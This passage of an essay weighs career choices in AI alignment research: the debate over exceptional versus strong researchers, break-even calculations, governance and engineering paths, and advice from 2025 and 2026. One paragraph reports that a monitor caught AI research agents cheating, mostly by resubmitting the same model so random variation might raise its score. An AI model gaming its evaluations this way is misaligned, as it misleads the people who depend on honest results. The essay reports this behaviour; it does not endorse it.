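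Choosing the next step is also a much smaller decision than choosing the problem. A researcher could be excellent at diagnosing crashed training runs and still spend ten years on the wrong theory of corrigibility.

### Three readings

One reading of these results is that AI takes over the work of strong researchers and leaves only research taste to people. Anthropic gives a moderate version, in which people set directions and Claude does the rest. If setting directions is five per cent of the work, each person could direct twenty times as many projects. Suppose two researchers each used to do two projects a year, and one in five of the better judge's projects is worthwhile, compared with one in twenty of the other's. The better judge would go from 0.4 worthwhile projects a year to eight, and the other from 0.1 to two. The better judge would still be four times as productive, but the difference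 between them would grow from 0.3 worthwhile projects a year to six.

This would support the case for a few exceptional researchers only if they alone had such taste. The papers that Kirgis and colleagues used suggest that other good researchers have it too. The agents fell short of what two ordinary teams of good researchers expect of a conference paper, a standard far below founding a paradigm.

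A second reading is that AI lets strong people do what only the best could do before. William Shockley's account of research output as about eight abilities multiplied together supports this. A researcher who was 50 per cent better than a colleague at all eight would produce about 25 times as much. If agents made the two equal at five of them, such as programming and analysing data, she would produce only about 3.4 times as much. A strong researcher with agents can also try many more ideas, which makes up for weaker judgment about what to try when a test can show which ones work. The agents in the trial by Chen and colleagues did this with their 150 attempts.

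Without such a test, a researcher who tries more things just has more results to judge, so taste matters again. Which of these two readings fits alignment depends largely on how much of the problem people can turn into a score. The second camp's work is easier to score than the theory the first camp is waiting for. People also have to build the tests. Chen and colleagues found that agents working on only one test got results that didn't generalise, so somebody had to choose and validate several tests for each failure, which strong researchers can do.

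The third reading is that AI will replace both kinds of researcher. Anthropic suggests that models may acquire research taste, as they have acquired other skills they once lacked, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is slight evidence for this. Anthropic also argues that great ideas matter less than people think, since in AI they come years apart and most progress between them is incremental. That may be true of making models more capable, but people who think alignment still lacks its founding idea would say it can't yet make incremental progress. Anthropic concedes that more computing power and data might not give models the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one.

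Even if agents had good taste, people would still have the problem of checking their work. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that important parts of alignment research are fuzzy and hard to supervise. They expect automated research on these parts to contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent tries to deceive anyone. Developers would then be confident that a system was safe when it wasn't.

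Chen and colleagues had a mild version of this problem on easily scored tasks. Their agents proposed 1,601 methods, far more than people could check by repeating the experiments. A monitor detected cheating in 39 of them. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted the same model so that random variation might raise its score.

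## What each view implies for choosing a career

Researchers do not yet agree on how much skill alignment needs, so a career choice that makes sense on one view may waste years on the other. Trevor Levin's 2022 post described the two camps, but it was mainly about how to choose despite this disagreement.

### Levin's argument and its withdrawal

Levin observed that people can seldom tell whether they would be very good at something until they try it. He also thought careers differ enormously in how much good they do. He concluded that an ambitious person should start with the career that would be most valuable if she turned out to be very good at it, and move down the list only when she has good evidence against it. He put technical safety research at the top because policy work and community-building help only if technical researchers eventually solve the problem.

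He recommended trying alignment research for a few months, perhaps by taking an introductory course or distilling existing research. In an appendix, another writer suggested a quicker first test, spending six hours looking for a solution to ELK, the problem behind ARC's prize. Alignment research might not be for you if those were among the worst six hours of your week.

Levin listed a few signs that someone should skip the trial. One was scoring below 700 out of 800 on the math section of the SAT, the American university admissions test, after studying reasonably hard. The others were having a position too valuable to leave, having good reason to expect exceptional success in another important career, and having good reason to think they were unsuited to research. He stressed "good reason" because he thought people gave up on research too easily.

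Levin's SAT cutoff is roughly the 90th percentile of test takers, so about nine in ten of those who pass this check are below the 99th percentile. But he accepted that if the first camp was right, even someone at the 99th percentile would be nearly useless as a researcher. That possibility was the main source of his doubts. He was about 90 per cent sure that more effective altruists should plan on technical research, but only about 70 per cent sure that more than half of those early in their careers should try it.

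He still told strong people to try, in case Redwood was right or distillation was scarce enough. He thought some of them didn't know their own ability, and that race and gender could be part of the reason. Students compared themselves with the few hundred highly visible people already in the field and decided they were less clever, when sometimes they only lacked vocabulary they could learn in a couple of weeks.

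In May 2023 Levin added a note withdrawing his conclusion. He now thought most effective altruists early in their careers should try to contribute to AI governance, through research, policy work or advocacy, except those with outlier talent for alignment research or those very well suited to something else. His main reason was that governance now seemed more tractable than he had thought, and alignment research less tractable.

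Levin stood by much of his reasoning, including the advice to start with the most important thing, but he had changed his mind about which career that was. He didn't say in the note that the first camp had been right about skill. In practice, though, his new advice was close to theirs, with the rare outlier doing research and most other people going into governance.

### The break-even odds

Levin pointed out that a small contribution to research outweighs one ten times as large to policy if research is more than ten times as valuable. Suppose a strong person's career in research is worth 10 if the field needs many strong researchers and 0 if it needs only a few exceptional ones, while her best alternative is worth 1 either way. If p is the probability she gives to the field needing many strong researchers, research has an expected value of 10p, which exceeds 1 when p is above ten per cent.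 She can therefore think the field probably needs only a few exceptional researchers and still choose research.

If strong researchers do harm worth −1 when the first camp is right, research is the better choice only if 10p − (1 − p) exceeds 1, which raises the threshold to about 18 per cent. The factor of ten affects the threshold more. If research is only twice as valuable as the alternative, the threshold is 50 per cent even without any harm. Levin's change of mind in 2023 amounted to lowering this factor.

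So far we have assumed that she is certain to get a research job. If she might not get one, but loses nothing by trying and can fall back on her alternative, the threshold stays at ten per cent however low her chances of being hired are. But preparing and applying take time. Suppose that time is worth 0.1, a tenth of the value of the alternative career, and she loses it whether or not anyone hires her. Getting the job gains her 10p − 1, so trying is worthwhile only if this gain multiplied by her chance of getting the job exceeds 0.1.

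| Chance of getting a research job | How likely the second camp must be to be right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 2% | 60% |
| 1% | Not worth trying even at 100% |

A reader of Levin's post estimated how much such time reduces a career's total impact. The reader assumed a five per cent chance each year that powerful AI would make all later efforts irrelevant, and productivity that grows by 30 per cent a year to a hundred times its starting level. A year's delay then reduces total impact by about 6.6 per cent, so the 0.1 in the table corresponds to a delay of about a year and a half. For a three-month trial, the figure would be less than 0.02, and the threshold would be about 13 per cent even with only a five per cent chance of a job.

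A short trial therefore makes sense for people with very different views about skill, provided it is long enough for them to learn something from it. For someone better suited to another career, a trial can do harm beyond the lost time. One reader persuaded Levin that months of self-taught machine learning could set back someone who wanted to influence government, and he softened the post.

Suppose that if the candidate turned down the research job, the runner-up would take it and do it 80 per cent as well. If strong researchers count, the candidate adds only 2 instead of 10 by taking the job, and the threshold rises to 50 per cent. But this assumes that a runner-up who misses out on the job does nothing useful. If the runner-up takes the alternative job instead, and also does that 80 per cent as well, the threshold falls back to 10 per cent. It is also 10 per cent if the employer would otherwise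 have left the post empty, as some employers in this field do.

An employer's second choice for a job may be worth about 80 per cent as much as the first. One reader calculated from a 2024 survey of effective altruist organisations that employers valued their first choice about 23 per cent more than their second in one group of jobs and 46 per cent more in another. That would make the second choice worth 81 or 68 per cent as much as the first. Individual answers varied widely, and an employer's willingness to pay is only a rough measure of how much good someone would do.

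### If only exceptional researchers count

On the first view, a strong person who isn't exceptional should look for work outside alignment research, and governance is the usual suggestion. In August 2024 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours moved AI governance above technical research in its career ranking. Its *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024) gives reasons that have little to do with ability. Governments had become more willing to act, more jobs were available, and companies were lobbying against regulation. Most of the risk might also come from misuse of AI and other dangers that alignment research doesn't address.

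Two of its other reasons should appeal to people with either view. Even a technical breakthrough needs policies to ensure companies use it, and decisions about the pace of AI development could give researchers more time. The second reason is especially strong for someone who thinks progress depends on a few people doing serial work, since hiring more researchers can't speed them up.

Strong engineers can use their technical skills in AI governance. 80,000 Hours mentions policies on computing power and norms for testing models for dangerous capabilities, which need people who understand the technology. It knew of many people with technical talent and good track records who had chosen governance because they thought they could do more there. But some governance jobs require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or residence in Washington or Brussels, and an excellent programmer may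 be bad at getting rival officials to agree.

Operations is another option. In May 2026 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi that more technical researchers were still welcome. But when his organisation asked others what talent they lacked most, many named operations, which includes management, accounting, hiring and finding offices. He also called communications and policy big bottlenecks, and thought people could move into such roles within a couple of months, even without a background in AI. Experienced professionals interviewed that year about their job searches would probably find this optimistic.

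People can also fund research, either by donating money they earn or by deciding who gets other people's money. By one estimate from 2026, only 30 to 60 people work on AI safety grants, and they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Advisers disagree about whether grantmaking is a job for beginners. Some recommend years of experience in the field first, but one grantmaker started straight after graduate school.

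The first view makes funding research an awkward alternative to doing it. If Eliezer Yudkowsky is right that hardly anyone can tell real progress from the appearance of it, a strong person who can't do useful research probably can't choose which research to fund either, and donors have the same difficulty. The median software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area earned $222,000 in 2020, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, so five such engineers giving a fifth of their salaries could pay one researcher the same amount. On the first view, their money would be very well spent if the researcher is exceptional and would otherwise be doing something else, and nearly wasted if not.

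A less common suggestion is to find exceptional people and make them more productive. A contributor to the forum discussion *What can people not smart/technical/”competent” enough for AI research/AI risk work do* wrote that "one doesn't have to be a genius to mentor geniuses". The contributor's example was Danielle Strachman, who mentored the first recipients of the Thiel Fellowship, which pays young people to pursue their own projects instead of university. She said she felt like an impostor among them at first. The contributor also wanted people to protect gifted children from the burden of school and give leading researchers personal chefs, health monitoring and emotional support.

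The health advice is speculative, but the rest follows from the first view. If one researcher is worth a hundred others, an assistant who saves her a tenth of her time does as much good as ten others. There can't be many such jobs, though, because a handful of exceptional people can use only a few dozen assistants. Another contributor to the same discussion rejected the premise and thought that good policy, education and funding matter more than talented individuals.

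80,000 Hours' *Building the field of AI safety* argues that an hour spent developing talent and infrastructure can enable many hours of direct work, and that too few people do this because those who are qualified prefer direct work. On the usual calculation, someone who spends five per cent of her career recruiting breaks even if her recruits together have a twentieth of her impact. Levin thought this was harder than it sounds, because people's impact is so unequal that even three recruits might not add up to that. Breaking even is harder still if only exceptional recruits count. If one recruit in a thousand is exceptional, a recruiter who brings in ten people a year will find one a century on average. She would do better to search among people who have already done something remarkable.

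The most radical option, which Yudkowsky has come to favour, is to work on raising human intelligence. Children born with the help of this work would need about twenty-five years to become researchers. Someone who chooses this career is therefore betting that AI will develop slowly, that governments will halt it for decades, or that scientists will find a way to make adults more intelligent.

### If strong researchers count

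On the second view, engineering is the obvious first step for many people. 80,000 Hours tells strong software engineers they can apply for supporting roles in experimental safety research immediately, even without a background in machine learning. It also collects rough tests, several from employers, of whether someone is a good fit for different jobs.

| Job | Rough test |
|---|---|
| Research engineer at Google DeepMind | Reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours |
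| Software engineer at Anthropic | Add a complex feature to a major machine learning library, or fix a very serious bug in one, with a few weeks' work |
| Theoretical researcher | Could have entered one of the ten best doctoral programmes in mathematics or theoretical computer science |
| Research lead | Usually has a doctorate; one of the twenty best machine learning programmes would probably expect two publications |

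These tests are demanding, but none requires von Neumann's ability. Someone with a full-time job and ten spare hours a week would need about seven months to put 300 hours into reproducing a paper. Among theorists without a research background, ARC looked for people who were creative, had experience designing algorithms or proving theorems, knew a broad range of mathematics and computer science, and had thought a lot about alignment.

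Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, gave similar advice in *AGI safety career advice* (2023). He thought first-year university mathematics was enough to start deep learning research, and that coding skill was a much more important prerequisite. He advised most people who had already decided on alignment but weren't machine learning researchers to prioritize practical research skills, for example by replicating papers, and to learn many of the theoretical foundations along the way. John Wentworth wants almost the reverse, with years of technical study before anyone approaches the core problems.

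The standard route used to be longer. An earlier 80,000 Hours profile, *AI safety researcher career review*, described a doctorate in machine learning as the usual first step for a researcher and engineering as a good alternative. One of its examples was Daniel Ziegler, who left a doctorate at Stanford, prepared for six weeks for an interview at OpenAI, and was hired. He was later the first author of Redwood's paper on the injury classifier. Another was Chris Olah, who has no university degree. Both are unusual people, so their careers are better evidence that employers will waive a doctorate than that an average dropout can have a similar career.

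Supervised programmes now offer some of what people used to need a degree for. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* recommends that anyone who can get a fellowship choose it over a degree, because fellowships teach safety research more directly. It also says that smaller programmes tend to place a larger share of their graduates in jobs than the famous ones do. Its author was rejected from a BlueDot course, later taught on one, and tells readers that a rejection doesn't mean they can't do the work.

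If a programme has room for three per cent of its applicants and ten per cent are good enough, it has to turn away at least seven good applicants for every three it accepts. A rejection is still some evidence that an applicant isn't good enough, and ten rejections are stronger evidence than one, especially if none of the ten programmes offered an interview.

The second view also makes management attractive. 80,000 Hours says jobs in technical safety are hard to get because there are too few managers, which fits what employers told MATS. A strong researcher can try managing by supervising one student project. If the student finishes sooner with her help and she looks forward to their meetings, she has some evidence that management suits her, which she wouldn't get from writing another paper of her own.

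### Judging your own ability

All this advice depends on people judging their own ability. One critic, drawing on experience in the field, argued that the word "genius" is too vague to help. Organisations, programme managers and coaches who look for geniuses seldom say what they are measuring, and the person judging probably isn't a genius. Candidates who are nervous or have an unfamiliar way of talking can seem less able in conversation than they are. Judges may also mistake a famous university or a prestigious fellowship for ability.

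The critic added that people associate brilliance with men, and cited an international study of stereotypes and research showing that the stereotype starts in childhood. In the best-known study of children, Lin Bian, Sarah-Jane Leslie and Andrei Cimpian (2017) found that five-year-old girls were about as likely as boys to think that members of their own sex were "really, really smart". Girls of six and seven were less likely than boys to think so, and less interested in a game that the researchers said was for "really, really smart" children.

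This makes it plausible that recruiters who look for genius undervalue women, and that some women rule themselves out. But the studies were of the general public and schoolchildren, and nobody has measured how many good people AI safety loses this way. One person who hires in effective altruism refuses to advise unsure applicants not to apply, believing that people are bad at judging their own fit and that women and ethnic minorities are more likely to count themselves out.

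The critic's historical example was the structure of the atom. John Nicholson, Anton van den Broek and several other little-remembered scientists each published one or two ideas, some of them wrong, which researchers such as Niels Bohr developed into breakthroughs. This supports the view that lesser contributions matter, although someone in the first camp would point out that the breakthroughs still required Bohr.

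One reader asked the critic for examples of valuable AI safety research by people who were far from being geniuses. Another thought this unfair, because it would mean publicly calling a working researcher unexceptional. The critic declined to give names, saying that any such judgement would be subjective, which was tactful but left the argument without its most useful evidence. The contribution statements in the interpretability papers support the same conclusion better, because they show how much of the work was engineering.

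Differences in ability can be real even when the word for them is vague. Olympiad scores predict research output to some extent, and an employer who ignored technical ability would hire many people who couldn't do the job. One writer who wanted to assure newcomers that the bar for contributing is low still conceded that below some level of intelligence it is hard to be of any net help, but thought humility and steady learning could make up for part of the difference. Someone pointed out in reply that the bar for contributing is much lower than the bar for getting a paid job, and that people often confuse the two.

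One careers adviser thought some people "obsess too much about intelligence" and greatly undervalue conscientiousness. The adviser suggested a plan that people can follow without deciding whether they are geniuses. They would read some technical research and replicate a few papers, then apply for jobs or bootcamps. If they got nowhere, they could learn more in industry or a doctoral programme, and if that failed too, they could move to governance, a supporting role or earning money to donate.

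That test measures the skills of a strong researcher, but someone who might be exceptional needs a different one. Levin passed on a suggestion he had heard from people at MIRI. The person writes down a solution to the alignment problem using whatever they know today, asks someone why it won't work, learns the mathematics the objection requires, and tries again until they start having new ideas. This exercise is closer to what Yudkowsky wants from researchers. It is hard to find someone who can explain what is wrong with a bad solution and has time to do so repeatedly.

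### Advice in 2025 and 2026

In June 2026, 80,000 Hours still listed governance first and technical research second among AI careers on its website. It still says research will be the best option for many people if it suits them. It thinks people who lead research probably have more impact than those who carry it out, but that how well a person fits a role matters more than the role itself. It also warns that researchers disagree so strongly that whatever you work on, someone will probably think it is useless.

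Neel Nanda told Rob Wiblin in a July 2025 interview that he had moved from expecting a "low chance of incredibly big deal" from interpretability to expecting a "high chance of medium big deal". He no longer hopes to reverse-engineer models completely and sees the field as one useful tool among many. This will disappoint anyone who entered the field hoping for the breakthrough that the first camp is waiting for, but it should encourage strong researchers, because a tool of that kind improves through many modest contributions.

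The practical advice to newcomers is also now to move faster. A guide to interpretability research, updated in September 2025, recommends spending at most a month on the basics, then doing small projects of one to five days, and only then attempting anything larger. A newcomer who follows it will know within a few months whether she enjoys research and can finish a project. She won't yet know whether she has good research taste, because finding out requires choosing problems and waiting to see which were worth working on.

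Employers' tests may be going out of date as well. An applicant who reproduced a paper in 2023 showed a skill that AI agents now largely have. Todd recommends starting with what is valuable today and moving towards the parts of a job that AI will take longer to do. He expects that partial automation will often raise demand for the people who do the rest. Radiologists, his example, spend only about a third of their time analysing images, so software that does this well makes them perhaps 20 or 30 per cent more productive and still leaves them plenty of other work. A research engineer who spends most of her time writing code is less protected than one who also designs the experiments.

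Todd also tells people to consider how far along they are in their careers. A senior official can use her influence now, while a new graduate may have more to offer in ten years and can sensibly plan for a slower scenario. This affects whether to start a doctorate, which takes four to six years. A student who began in the autumn of 2026 would finish between 2030 and 2032. Todd told Qureshi that Jack Clark of Anthropic gives a 60 per cent chance that AI will have automated AI research by the end of 2028. Still, 80,000 Hours advises people not to base the decision on such forecasts alone. It argues that people spend the first couple of years in any career mostly learning the basics, that a doctoral student with a good supervisor and topic can do useful work before she finishes, and that she can leave fairly easily if time turns out to be shorter than she thought.
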